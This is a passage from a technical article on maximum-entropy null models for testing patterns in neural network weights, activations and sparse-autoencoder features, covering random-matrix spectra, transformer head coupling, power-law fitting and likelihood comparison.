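Only the term −N x_i / 2σ² comes from the constraint. The logarithms come from the change of variables and act as a reference measure, because they reflect how many matrices share a given set of eigenvalues. The last sum falls to minus infinity when two eigenvalues coincide, so eigenvalues are rarely close together. Their distribution has a lighter tail than the exponential found earlier for independent eigenvalues with a fixed mean.

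In a large matrix the eigenvalues lie close to their most probable arrangement. Setting the derivative with respect to each x_i to zero, and writing ρ for the density of eigenvalues, gives

∫ ρ(y) / (x − y) dy = (1/2γ) [1/σ² − (1 − γ)/x],

where the integral is a principal value. The solution is the Marchenko–Pastur law,

ρ(x) = √[(x₊ − x)(x − x₋)] / (2πγσ²x), with x± = σ²(1 ± √γ)²,

and ρ(x) = 0 outside the two edges. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns has γ = 0.25. With σ = 1, the edges are (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. The eigenvalues average 1, their density peaks at 0.45, and the largest one rarely strays more than a few hundredths from 2.25.

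The variance null fixes only the scale of the spectrum, so it can test almost every other property of the spectrum. An eigenvalue of 5 in a trained matrix with the same shape and variance would clearly contradict the null, but it would not show which assumption failed. The entries might have heavy tails, some neurons might have much larger weights than others, or the entries might be correlated.

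More constraints can separate these cases. Randomly permuting the entries of W keeps their histogram but destroys their arrangement, so any large eigenvalues that survive can be explained by the sizes of the entries alone. Another option is to fix the expected sum of squares in every row and column. The entries are still independent and Gaussian, but the variance of w_ij becomes 1/(2(a_i + b_j)), with one multiplier for each row and each column. This null also produces the large eigenvalues that come only from a few neurons with large weights. Because each null preserves what it constrains, permutation cannot be used to test whether the histogram of entries is unusual, and fixing the row and column sums of squares cannot be used to test whether the neurons are unequal.

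### Fixing the singular values and randomising the directions

An analyst can instead keep the whole spectrum and randomise only the directions. Every matrix is a product USVᵀ, in which S holds the singular values and U and V hold the output and input directions. The analyst leaves S unchanged and multiplies one set of directions by a random rotation. If nothing else is known, the maximum-entropy choice is the uniform (Haar) distribution over rotations. The analyst can draw from it by filling a square matrix with independent Gaussian numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of unit length, one after another. This null tests whether the directions of one matrix line up with those of another. It cannot test a power law in the weight spectrum, because every sample has the original singular values.

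Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applied this null to whole language models. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a vector of d numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual neurons all read from this vector and add their results to it. For a component that writes through a matrix W and a later one that reads through a matrix R, Wang defines the coupling coefficient

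C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is between 0 and 1, and its square is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl.

Here p_k is the k-th input direction's share of the sum of R's squared singular values, q_l is the l-th output direction's share of the same sum for W, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions.

The chance level follows quickly. A unit vector's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random rotation favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. The weights p_k q_l also add up to 1. Hence E[C²] = 1/d for any singular values. The spread around this average does depend on the singular values:

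Var[C²] = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) · (Σ p_k² − 1/d)(Σ q_l² − 1/d).

If either matrix stretches all d directions equally, C² does not vary. Neurons are the opposite extreme, because each one reads along one direction and writes along another. For a pair of neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction, and C² follows a Beta(½, (d − 1)/2) distribution. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so the typical cosine is 1/√768, or 0.036. Wang compared this distribution with all 622,854,144 pairs in which one neuron could feed another in a later layer.

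| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 13.8 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

The tail has far more pairs than chance predicts, but pairs above 0.20 make up only 0.02% of the total, and the bulk of the distribution matches chance. Wang calls the 2,066 pairs above 0.50 "wires". On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

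Attention heads depart from chance much more widely. A head compares queries with keys to determine how much it attends to each token, then copies values from those tokens, so an earlier head can influence it through three channels (queries, keys and values). In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs in the key channel are at least two standard deviations above the chance level and 34% are at least two below. The shares are 61% and 27% for queries, and 25% and 65% for values. In each of the seven models Wang mapped, the largest of which has 6.9 billion parameters, between 70% and 89% of head pairs are at least two standard deviations from chance in either direction, averaged over the channels. Randomly initialised models have only 2–3% on each side, about what the null predicts. In checkpoints of two Pythia models, strong coupling appears within the first thousand training steps. Most of the below-chance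 pairs appear later, although 7% of pairs in the smaller model's value channel are already below chance at step 1,000.

These shares show that training aligns the heads' directions, but not that most pairs of heads have a specific connection. The rotation null treats all d directions of the residual stream as equivalent. If every head learned to use the same few dozen directions, nearly every pair would couple above chance without any connection specific to that pair. This could happen, perhaps, because the token embeddings lie mostly along those directions. A null that also fixed the average read and write directions across heads would remove the coupling that comes from these shared directions.

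Averaged over the channels, 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 small are at least two standard deviations above the rotation null, far too many to count as individual connections. Wang therefore replaces this theoretical null, which follows from an assumption about rotations, with an empirical null fitted to the measured scores. From each pair's C, Wang subtracts the median for pairs in the same channel and the same number of layers apart, then divides by a robust estimate of those pairs' spread. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 5%, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections stand out. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation instead inflates the spread by up to five times and removes 61% of these connections.

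An empirical null can show that one pair is unusual among trained pairs, but not that trained pairs in general differ from chance, because the null is built from those pairs. It also assumes that real connections are rare, which is false for connections from the token embedding because nearly every head reads it. The same trade-off arises with weight spectra when an analyst adjusts σ until the Marchenko–Pastur curve fits most of a trained spectrum. The fit can then isolate a few outlying eigenvalues, but it no longer tests whether the whole matrix has the spectrum implied by its measured variance.

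Wang checked the selected connections with an intervention. These connections divide GPT-2's heads into five communities. One community has 30 heads and includes all five known induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang showed the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Freezing the outputs of the 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this improvement, while freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so other heads in the community also contribute to copying. This is good evidence for the community as a group, but it does not test individual connections. It also does not show that the many head pairs far from the rotation null exchange information,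 because Wang's map shows which channels the weights allow but not which ones the model uses.

### Fixing the covariance of the activations

For activations, the natural facts to fix are the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The maximum-entropy distribution is then the multivariate Gaussian,

p(x) ∝ exp[−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

A sample from this null is μ + Lz, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ and z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The null's covariance has the same eigenvalues as the measured covariance, so if those eigenvalues follow a power law, the null has the same power law with the same exponent, whatever produced it in the network.

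The distribution matches the measured covariance exactly, but a finite sample from it has a different spectrum. If 768 activations were uncorrelated with variance 1, every true eigenvalue would be 1. Their covariance measured on 3,072 tokens would have eigenvalues between about 0.25 and 2.25, because 768/3,072 is again γ = 0.25. Analysts should therefore draw as many artificial tokens as they have real ones. If they need the artificial sample's covariance to match exactly, they can first transform the sample so its covariance is the identity, and then apply L.

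An analyst can then test for structure beyond the covariance, for example by measuring the fourth moment. Along any direction, a Gaussian's fourth central moment is three times its squared variance. For a feature that is on for 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, it is 98 times the squared variance. An analyst could also train an SAE on the Gaussian samples. If its features had the same distribution of firing frequencies as those of an SAE trained on real activations, the covariance would be enough to explain that distribution. The null must also have the same range as the data. Many networks set negative neuron activations to zero, so a Gaussian null for those neurons would fail merely because it allows negative values. Restricting the reference measure to non-negative values solves this, but the multipliers then have to be found numerically.

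The Gaussian null also draws every token independently, even though neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, faced the same problem in neuroscience, where a recording is a three-way table of neurons, times and experimental conditions. They fixed the covariance along each axis. For a language model, the axes could be texts, positions in the text, and activation coordinates.

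The null is again Gaussian. After subtracting the mean and rotating each axis to the eigenvectors of its covariance, the entries of the table are independent, and the entry at (i, j, k) has variance

1 / (a_i + b_j + c_k),

with one multiplier for each position along each axis. The analyst adjusts the multipliers until the variances add up to the measured eigenvalues on all three axes, draws the entries, and rotates back. For 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and 768 activation coordinates, 1,896 multipliers determine the variances of more than 98 million entries. This null reproduces the spectrum along every axis, including how smoothly activations change from one token to the next. It can test patterns that tie the axes together, such as activations that rotate through a plane as a text proceeds.

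### Fixing how often features fire

An SAE's output can be simplified to a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. If the analyst fixes only each feature's firing rate, then under the maximum-entropy null each cell is independently one with probability equal to that rate. Because the null takes the firing rates as given, the analyst can't use it to test whether they follow Zipf's law. The analyst can use it to test how often two features fire together, how many features are active on one token, and how often the same combination of features recurs. Song and colleagues could have tested their power law against this null, because it concerned recurring combinations of hidden units.

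Some tokens activate more features than others, which makes features appear to fire together even if they have no specific relation. De Bie (2009), in *Explicit probabilistic models for databases and networks*, handles this by fixing the expected totals of both rows and columns. The cells are still independent, and the probability that feature j fires on token i is

1 / (1 + exp(−a_i − b_j)).

A popular shortcut estimates the probability that a feature fires on a token as the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of firings. When the totals have heavy tails, this estimate can exceed 1. For example, 100,000 tokens with an average of 50 active features give 5 million firings. For a feature that fires on 60,000 of those tokens and a token with 100 active features, the shortcut gives 1.2. Fitting the maximum-entropy model takes little compute because rows with equal totals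 share a multiplier, as do columns with equal totals. De Bie fitted it to 88,162 supermarket purchases and 16,470 products in 2.8 seconds on a laptop of the time.

Fixing how often each pair of features fires together gives the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(x) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij x_i x_j),

where x_i is 1 if feature i fires and 0 if it doesn't. To sample, start from any pattern, pick a feature i, and switch it on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−h_i − Σ_j J_ij x_j)), using the current state of the other features. Many repetitions over all the features produce a draw from the model. To fit the model, the analyst compares the draws with the data and adjusts h and J until the rates and pair frequencies agree. The fitted model can only test patterns that involve three or more features, or summaries that depend on them.

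The main obstacle is size. With N features the model has N(N + 1)/2 parameters, or about 128 million for a dictionary of 16,000 features. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (2014) notes that even measuring the probabilities of all patterns directly is generally impractical beyond about 20 neurons. Rare features are another problem, because two independent features that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together only 0.1 times, on average, in 100,000 tokens. Most such pairs never fire together in the data, so an exact fit would set their J_ij to minus infinity and make the combination impossible under the model. An analyst has to penalise extreme values of J or restrict the model to common features.

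Savin and Tkačik describe intermediate nulls that are easier to fit. One of them fixes the probability that exactly k units are active at once, for every k, and needs about one parameter per unit. They suggest adding constraints one at a time and checking when the pattern of interest appears in the artificial data. For features, an analyst could start with the firing rates, then add the distribution of the number of active features per token, and finally add constraints on pairs of features.

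### Exact constraints and shuffles

The nulls for entry variance and firing rates fix these quantities only on average over many artificial datasets, so a single dataset may miss the target. An analyst can instead require every dataset to meet the constraint exactly. For matrix integrals, *Cardy random matrix theory* (2026) contrasts an exponential weight, which enforces a constraint on average, with a delta function, which excludes every matrix that violates it. Physicists make the same distinction between a system whose energy fluctuates around a fixed average and one whose energy is constant.

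Shuffling a dataset imposes constraints exactly. For example, reassigning each feature's firings to random tokens, separately for each feature, preserves every feature's total and removes all relations between features. Savin and Tkačik argue that such shuffles usually correspond to simple maximum-entropy models, in this case the model with independent features. Maximum entropy can also impose combinations of constraints that no known shuffle can, such as each neuron's response to a stimulus together with the total correlations between neurons.

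The maximum-entropy null for given row and column totals is closely related, but not identical, to a well-known shuffle. De Bie proved that the null gives the same probability to any two tables with the same totals, so the samples whose totals match the data exactly are uniformly distributed over such tables. The shuffle samples from that uniform distribution. It repeatedly finds two tokens and two features where feature A fires only on the first token and feature B only on the second, and swaps them, which leaves all totals unchanged. Scrambling a large table can take many swaps, while the maximum-entropy model produces independent samples directly.

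For a single constraint on a large matrix, it hardly matters whether the constraint is fixed exactly or only on average. In the 4,000-by-1,000 Gaussian matrix, the sum of squared weights varies by only about 0.07% between samples. The choice matters more for features, because there are thousands of constraints and many of them involve only a few firings. If only its expected total is fixed, a feature that fired once in the data is missing from about 37% of samples and fires more than once in about 26%. If 10,000 features fired once each, around 3,700 of them would be missing from each sample, which would change the rare end of the frequency plot, whereas shuffling keeps the plot exactly the same.

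Some constraints are exact because of how the network works. For example, certain SAEs always keep the k most active features for each token. If k = 32, a null that fixes the number of active features only on average would often give a token 26 or 38, so any test sensitive to that number would reject the null for a reason unrelated to learning. Reassigning each feature's firings separately has the same problem, because it preserves how often each feature fires but not how many features fire on each token, whereas the swap procedure preserves both.

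## Comparing likelihoods: what the constraint explains and what is left

Artificial datasets drawn from a null model show whether a pattern is unusual, and likelihood measures, in nats, how much of the pattern each constraint accounts for. When an analyst adds constraints to a null model, the misfit of the original model splits exactly into a part that the new constraints explain and a part left for a mechanism to explain. The second part is harder to turn into evidence, because the observations are often dependent and most proposed mechanisms do not yet assign probabilities to data.

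### How the misfit splits

Let p be the distribution of the data. Let q0 be the maximum-entropy distribution that satisfies a few constraints, and q1 the one that satisfies those constraints and some more, with the same reference measure. Both have the exponential form derived earlier, so the reference measure cancels in ln q1(x) − ln q0(x), which leaves a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained functions f_k(x). The average of that sum depends only on the averages of the f_k, and p and q1 share those averages. Hence

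D(p‖q0) − D(p‖q1) = ⟨ln q1 − ln q0⟩ under p = ⟨ln q1 − ln q0⟩ under q1 = D(q1‖q0),

where D(p‖q) is the KL divergence from p to q. Rearranging gives

D(p‖q0) = D(q1‖q0) + D(p‖q1).

The first term on the right is what the added constraints explain, and the second is what remains. No model can beat q1 by more than D(p‖q1) nats per observation on average, because the best possible model is p itself.

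The two terms are also entropy differences, S(q0) − S(q1) and S(q1) − S(p). For the imaginary autoencoder with four features, the uniform model's misfit of 0.173 nats per firing splits into 0.162 explained by the mean rank and 0.011 left over. The split is exact only if the constrained averages come from p. On a new sample the averages differ slightly, so the two parts no longer add up exactly to the total misfit.

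### A thousand draws from a power law

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 independent draws from p(x) = 2x^(−3) for x ≥ 1, an exact power law with α = 3. The distribution's mean is 2 and its mean logarithm is 0.5. For simplicity, suppose the sample has exactly these averages.

Fixing only the mean gives the exponential exp(−(x − 1)), whose average log-likelihood is −(2 − 1) = −1 nat per draw. Fixing only the mean logarithm gives the power law, whose average is ln 2 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.807. The difference is 0.193 nats per draw, or 193 nats for the whole sample, which is a likelihood ratio of about 10⁸⁴ in favor of the power law.

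Fixing both the mean of x and the mean of log x gives a density proportional to x^(−a) exp(−λx). The power law already has a mean of 2, so the solution is a = 3 and λ = 0. Adding the mean constraint to the logarithmic constraint therefore gains nothing, while adding the logarithmic constraint to the mean constraint gains the full 0.193 nats. How much a constraint explains depends on which constraints the analyst has already imposed.

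These numbers rule out the mean as an explanation of the tail. They are not evidence that anything was learned, because any process that produces the density 2x^(−3), even a random-number generator, gives −0.807 nats per draw. The logarithmic constraint leaves zero remainder, but this doesn't explain the tail either, because taking the mean logarithm from the data amounts to fitting a power law.

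The 193 nats are also an average over samples, and individual samples vary widely. About one sample in ten contains a value above 100. If the exponential's rate stays at 1, a draw of 100 adds 86 nats to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the power law. Much of the evidence against a light tail comes from rare large values, so an analyst should check how much the few largest observations contribute to the ratio.

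### Connected information and the choice of constraints

*Network information and connected correlations* (Schneidman, Still and colleagues, 2003) applies the same split to groups of variables such as neurons. It starts with the maximum-entropy distribution that matches each variable's own distribution, then also matches all pairs, then all triples, and so on up to the full distribution. The connected information of order k is the drop in entropy between matching all groups of k − 1 variables and matching all groups of k. The drops are never negative, and they add up to the total difference in entropy between independent variables and the data.

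Suppose two on-off variables are independent coin flips, and a third is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair of variables is then independent, and the full bit of structure (0.693 nats) appears only at the third order. If the third variable is instead on when both coins are on, the pairwise distributions determine the joint distribution, and all 0.81 bits of structure appear at the second order. An analyst who adds constraints on SAE features one step at a time can report the drop in entropy at each step.

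A drop at the third order can occur without a three-way mechanism. In one of Schneidman and colleagues' examples, a hidden fourth variable switches the other three between two kinds of pairwise interaction, which makes the visible three appear to interact as a triple. Some kinds of noise have the same effect. An SAE that fails to learn one of the network's features could also make the features it does learn appear to interact this way.

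The entropy formula also suggests a rule for choosing constraints. The remaining misfit is S(q) − S(p), and S(p) does not depend on the model, so among sets of constraints of a given size, the best fit comes from the set whose maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest entropy. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* traces this minimax entropy principle to work on computational vision in the 1990s and applies it to a recording of 1,416 neurons in the mouse hippocampus. Fixing each neuron's mean activity and the full distribution of activity along the direction of greatest variance lowered the entropy by 8.4 bits, about 5% of the entropy of independent neurons. The model also predicted the long upper tail in the number of neurons active at once, which it was not fitted to, but it predicted activity along the direction of second-greatest variance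 poorly.

Minimax entropy is a good rule for describing data, but it is risky for building a null model because, with enough candidate constraints, it will usually find one that accounts for the pattern under test. In the example with 1,000 draws, the exponential has entropy 1 and the power law 0.807, so the rule picks the logarithmic constraint and leaves nothing to explain. An analyst who wants a null model should first list the constraints that can be justified independently of the data, then use minimax entropy to choose among them.

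### Fitting the power law and testing the fit

A straight-line fit cannot enter a likelihood comparison, because the line is usually not a normalised distribution and so assigns no probabilities. Its R² is also almost useless as a test. In a large sample from the exponential null above, a line fitted to the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of value has an R² of 0.92, even though the tail is far from a power law. *Visual Words Meet BM25* took R² values in this range as confirmation of a heavy tail. Clauset and colleagues note that a low R² would count against a power law, but that low values are rare whatever the true distribution is. The usual error bars on the slope are also wrong, because the regression formulas assume independent errors, while neighbouring points in a cumulative or rank plot share most of their data.

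The procedure that Clauset and colleagues recommend instead has become standard:

1. For each candidate threshold x_min, fit α by maximum likelihood to the values above it. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit, and keep the x_min with the smallest distance.
2. Generate artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resample the real data below it. Repeat the whole fit, including the search for x_min, on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose KS distance is larger than the real one. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.
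3. Compare the power law with other distributions by their likelihood ratio.

Too low a threshold biases α by including data that do not follow the power law, and too high a threshold discards usable data. With n values above the threshold, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.06 for the 1,000 draws. Each artificial dataset needs its own fit because a curve fitted to data lies closer to them than a curve chosen in advance. The textbook KS table assumes a curve chosen in advance, so it is too lenient for a fitted one. Goldstein, Morris and Yen computed a corrected table for a fitted exponent in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. A p-value accurate to about 0.01 takes roughly 2,500 artificial datasets. For firing counts, every step needs the discrete power law.

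The search for x_min works well when the tail has about 1,000 or more values, but a 768-by-768 weight matrix has only 768 eigenvalues in total. The search also picks the range where the power law fits best, which biases the comparison against every other distribution. An analyst comparing a power law with a maximum-entropy null should at least fit both to the same values above x_min, and should check whether the result holds at other thresholds.

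Very large samples create the opposite problem. Real data never follow a simple formula exactly, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that large databases make every deviation statistically significant. In *powerlaw*, which documents a software package for these methods, Alstott, Bullmore and Plenz (2013) therefore recommend comparing candidate distributions instead of testing one alone. Reporting the KL divergence per observation next to the total also helps. A misfit of 0.001 nats per firing is very small, but over a million independent firings it adds up to 1,000 nats, which is overwhelming evidence that the misfit is real.

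### Vuong's test and the usual rivals

A positive log-likelihood ratio might be due to chance. Vuong's test treats the ratio R as a sum of n independent terms, r_i = ln p_1(x_i) − ln p_2(x_i), and estimates their standard deviation σ from the sample. It then computes

z = R / (σ√n).

If the two models were equally close to the truth, even if neither were true, z would approximately follow a standard normal distribution in a large sample, and values beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time. In tests on artificial data, Clauset and colleagues found that choosing a model by the sign of R alone often confused power laws with log-normals, but that ignoring ratios with a high p-value cut the errors to a few per thousand.

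A likelihood ratio can be very large without being statistically significant. Alstott and colleagues fitted data on the number of people affected by US power blackouts. The log-likelihood was 12.8 nats higher for the power law than for the exponential, a likelihood ratio of about 350,000, yet z was 1.43 and p was 0.15. The ratio compares the probability of the observed blackouts under the two models, while Vuong's p-value also depends on how unevenly individual blackouts contribute to that ratio. Here one or two enormous blackouts probably account for most of the 12.8 nats.

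The 1,000 draws have the same problem in a purer form. When the rival is an exponential, r_i contains a term proportional to x, which has infinite variance under a power law with α of 3 or less. The estimate of σ then keeps growing with the sample size, and for α below 3 the normal approximation fails, although Clauset and colleagues state that the technical conditions for the test hold for all the models they consider. It is safer to draw many datasets from the fitted exponential, fit both models to each, and count how often R is as large as the observed value.

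Beating the exponential is only a minimum requirement. The more serious rivals are a power law with an exponential cutoff and a log-normal.

The cutoff version fixes both the mean and the mean logarithm. Because it includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0, its best fit can never have a lower likelihood, and Vuong's test does not apply. If the pure power law is true, twice the log-likelihood gain roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a gain of 1.35 nats gives p = 0.1. This approximation is also unreliable when α is 3 or less, because x then has infinite variance. Clauset and colleagues clearly preferred the cutoff version for almost a dozen of their 24 datasets.

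The log-normal is also a maximum-entropy distribution. Above a threshold of 1, its density is proportional to

x^(−1 + μ/s²) exp(−(ln x)² / 2s²),

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of ln x before the cut at the threshold. It fixes the averages of ln x and (ln x)². If s grows while μ = −(α − 1)s², the last factor flattens out and the density approaches x^(−α). The log-normal above a threshold thus has the power law as a limiting case, and a fit that allows any μ and s cannot score worse than the power law. A positive ratio in favour of the power law can arise only if the fitting routine stops short of that limit.

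This helps explain why Clauset and colleagues, who treat the power law and the log-normal as separate families, could rule out the log-normal for only one of their 24 datasets. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the power law never fit pretrained models significantly better than the log-normal did, but exact power laws could also have produced that result. The log-normal's better fit to their pooled eigenvalues is more informative.

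### Dependent observations

All these tests multiply the probabilities of individual observations, which is correct only if the observations are independent. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, generated sequences in which the numbers follow an exact power law with α = 1.5 but each number depends on the one before. The standard procedure rejected the power law in nearly every long sequence. Correlated data contain fewer independent observations than data points, so they deviate further from the true curve than the test allows.

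Gerlach and Altmann's remedy is to shuffle the sequence, draw subsamples of various sizes, and run the usual test on each. They also estimate a correlation length τ*, the distance at which two observations become effectively independent, and rely on the result at a sample size of about N/τ*. In the artificial example, 100,000 observations with τ* = 407 are equivalent to about 245 independent ones, and at that size the test rejects the true law 5% of the time, as it should. For 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California, the test on the full data rejects the usual law for magnitudes. They estimate τ* at 791 earthquakes, and the corrected test no longer rejects the law. The Internet's distribution of connections fails the power-law test even after the correction.

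Dependence inflates likelihood ratios in the same way. If the 1,000 draws were really 20 independent values, each recorded 50 times, the expected lead over the exponential would fall from 193 nats to 3.9, although the average per draw would not change.

For SAE features, the analyst must first decide what counts as an observation. In a model of which feature fires next, each firing is an observation, and nearby firings are correlated because neighbouring tokens share a topic. When modelling how frequencies are distributed across a dictionary of 16,000 features, each feature is one observation, so a larger text makes the frequencies more precise but doesn't add observations.

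Eigenvalues need a different treatment because they have no time order to shuffle and, in the standard random matrices, they repel each other. This repulsion keeps their histogram much closer to its theoretical curve than a histogram of independent draws would be. Among 1,000 independent values, the number below the true median typically varies by about 16, while for the eigenvalues of a large Gaussian matrix it varies by only about one. A KS test that assumes independence can therefore miss decisive departures from the theoretical curve.

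The correct likelihood uses the joint density of all the eigenvalues. The density given earlier for the Gaussian null contains a factor |x_i − x_j| for each pair of eigenvalues, which produces the repulsion. If a rival model has the same factors and differs only in how it weights single eigenvalues, the factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, but the normalising constants do not, because each is an integral that includes the repulsion. Summing the logarithms of a fitted one-dimensional density leaves out the repulsion. The M eigenvalues of a layer also come from a single matrix, so analysts need other layers or separately trained networks to see how much the spectrum varies.

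### How a mechanism enters the comparison

A mechanism can be compared with a null model by likelihood only if it assigns probabilities to the data, and the claim that training produces heavy tails does not. A usable theory would give the distribution of the eigenvalues or firing counts. Its parameters would either be fixed by measured properties of the network or be fitted to the data and counted as free parameters in the comparison.

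Each free parameter typically raises the log-likelihood of the data used for fitting by about half a nat by chance, even if it describes nothing real. Scoring the models on held-out data removes this advantage if the held-out data are independent of the rest. This means holding out whole texts for firing counts, and whole layers or, better, separately trained networks for spectra. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each parameter fitted to n observations, which is about 3.5 nats for 1,000 observations.

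The table applies this penalty to the worked example. It adds two hypothetical mechanisms that predict α from the settings of the training run, without using the 1,000 draws.

| Model | Free parameters | Expected log-likelihood | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean fixed from the data | 1 | −1,000.0 | −1,003.5 |
| Power law, mean logarithm fixed from the data | 1 | −806.9 | −810.3 |
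| Both averages fixed from the data | 2 | −806.9 | −813.8 |
| Mechanism that predicts α = 2.9 | 0 | −808.1 | −808.1 |
| Mechanism that predicts α = 2.5 | 0 | −844.5 | −844.5 |

The mechanism that predicts 2.9 is slightly wrong but still scores higher than the fitted power law, because its exponent was not fitted to the data. Any prediction within about 0.15 of the true exponent would also score higher. A mechanism can therefore beat a null with a logarithmic constraint even though the two have the same mathematical form. The difference here is only about 2 nats, so one such success would be weak evidence. A mechanism that predicted the exponents of 50 independent networks equally well would score about 110 nats higher than a null that fitted each exponent separately.

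The mechanism that predicts an exponent of 2.5 still fits better than the exponential by more than 150 nats. A paper that compared it only with the exponential could report overwhelming support for the mechanism even though its exponent is wrong.

Searching for a model also adds flexibility that the parameter count leaves out. An analyst who tries 20 sets of constraints and reports the best should subtract a further ln 20, or 3.0 nats, if all 20 seemed equally plausible beforehand. Alstott and colleagues suggest limiting the candidates to distributions that a plausible process in the field could generate, since a flexible enough curve can always fit.

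### Description length and surprise accounting

Minimum description length (MDL) measures fit and complexity in the same units. Encoding an outcome x with a model q takes −ln q(x) nats, and the best model minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the data encoded with it. For a smooth model fitted to a large number n of observations, stating each parameter to a useful precision takes about ½ ln n nats, the same as the BIC penalty. By this measure too, the mechanism that predicts 2.9 gives a slightly shorter description of the 1,000 draws than the fitted power law.

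The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that develops mathematical methods for explaining what neural networks do, uses a related measure called total surprise. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024) defines it as the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains in the phenomenon given the explanation, both in bits. The surprise of the explanation counts how many of its features happened to work out for no apparent reason.

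ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip and the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times in four on random inputs, adds 1 bit of explanation and lowers the total to 107 bits. Checking 15 matched pairs of gate inputs and 7 matched pairs of gates brings the length of the explanation to 23 bits. These checks show that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the output must be TRUE and no bits are left to explain.

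Under MDL, by contrast, the best model of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", the shortest description that fits them perfectly, but it does not explain why this circuit behaves that way. Similarly, a fitted power law scores well under MDL because it compresses a spectrum's eigenvalues well, but an explanation of the network would still have to show how training led to that exponent. Surprise accounting is closer to what researchers want to know when they ask whether a power law needs a mechanism.

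It is also much less well defined. The number of bits depends on what the analyst would have expected by default, such as coin flips for the gates, and this choice has the same role as the reference measure in maximum entropy. The default is obvious for a circuit built from random gates, but two careful analysts could choose different defaults for a trained network and count different numbers of bits.

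ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks published in January 2026, adds the criterion that an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. One of the networks has 10 parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Its explanation has a total surprise of 40 bits: 14 from the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 from comparisons of coefficients in four regions of the input, and 22 from two near-equalities that hold to about 1 part in 2,000. Training plausibly had to supply that many bits of optimisation. The largest model that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a serious attempt to explain one with 432 failed.

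ARC has since put more effort into a different test, which is whether an estimate derived from a network's structure can match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC's best guess, as of June 2026, is that an object's structure can be expressed as a short program that specifies a distribution. The object is a typical draw from that distribution, even if it looks very unusual under another. A mechanistic alternative to a maximum-entropy null also has to supply such a program. ARC does not yet have a general way to find these programs, and says it does not fully understand any non-trivial example.

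## Weight spectra tested against the random-matrix null

The simplest null model for a weight matrix fixes only the variance of its entries and predicts the Marchenko–Pastur law. Most well-trained networks deviate widely from that law. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney based a theory of training on how these networks deviate, and other groups have since questioned both the theory's power laws and what those power laws mean.

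### The "5+1 phases"

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) examined the fully connected layers of image and language networks. LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998 that they retrained, stays fairly close to the null. In one of its layers, which has 500 eigenvalues, a Marchenko–Pastur curve fits those below about 3.5, a few lie just above that edge, and several isolated ones reach almost 25. Under the null, the largest eigenvalue would rarely be more than a few per cent above the edge.

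By contrast, no Marchenko–Pastur curve fits even the bulk of the spectrum of the 4,096-by-4,096 layer in AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The spectrum decays smoothly into a long tail with α = 2.25.

Martin and Mahoney model a trained weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. As the signal grows, the matrix's spectrum passes through five phases. A sixth phase, the "+1", is a failure of training. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), they produced the first five phases in one small network, MiniAlexNet, by changing only the batch size (the number of training examples in each update).

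| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size in MiniAlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur law | 250 or more |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues just above the edge | 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | Random bulk and separate large eigenvalues | 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Below 32 |
| Heavy-tailed | No recognisable edge | 2 |
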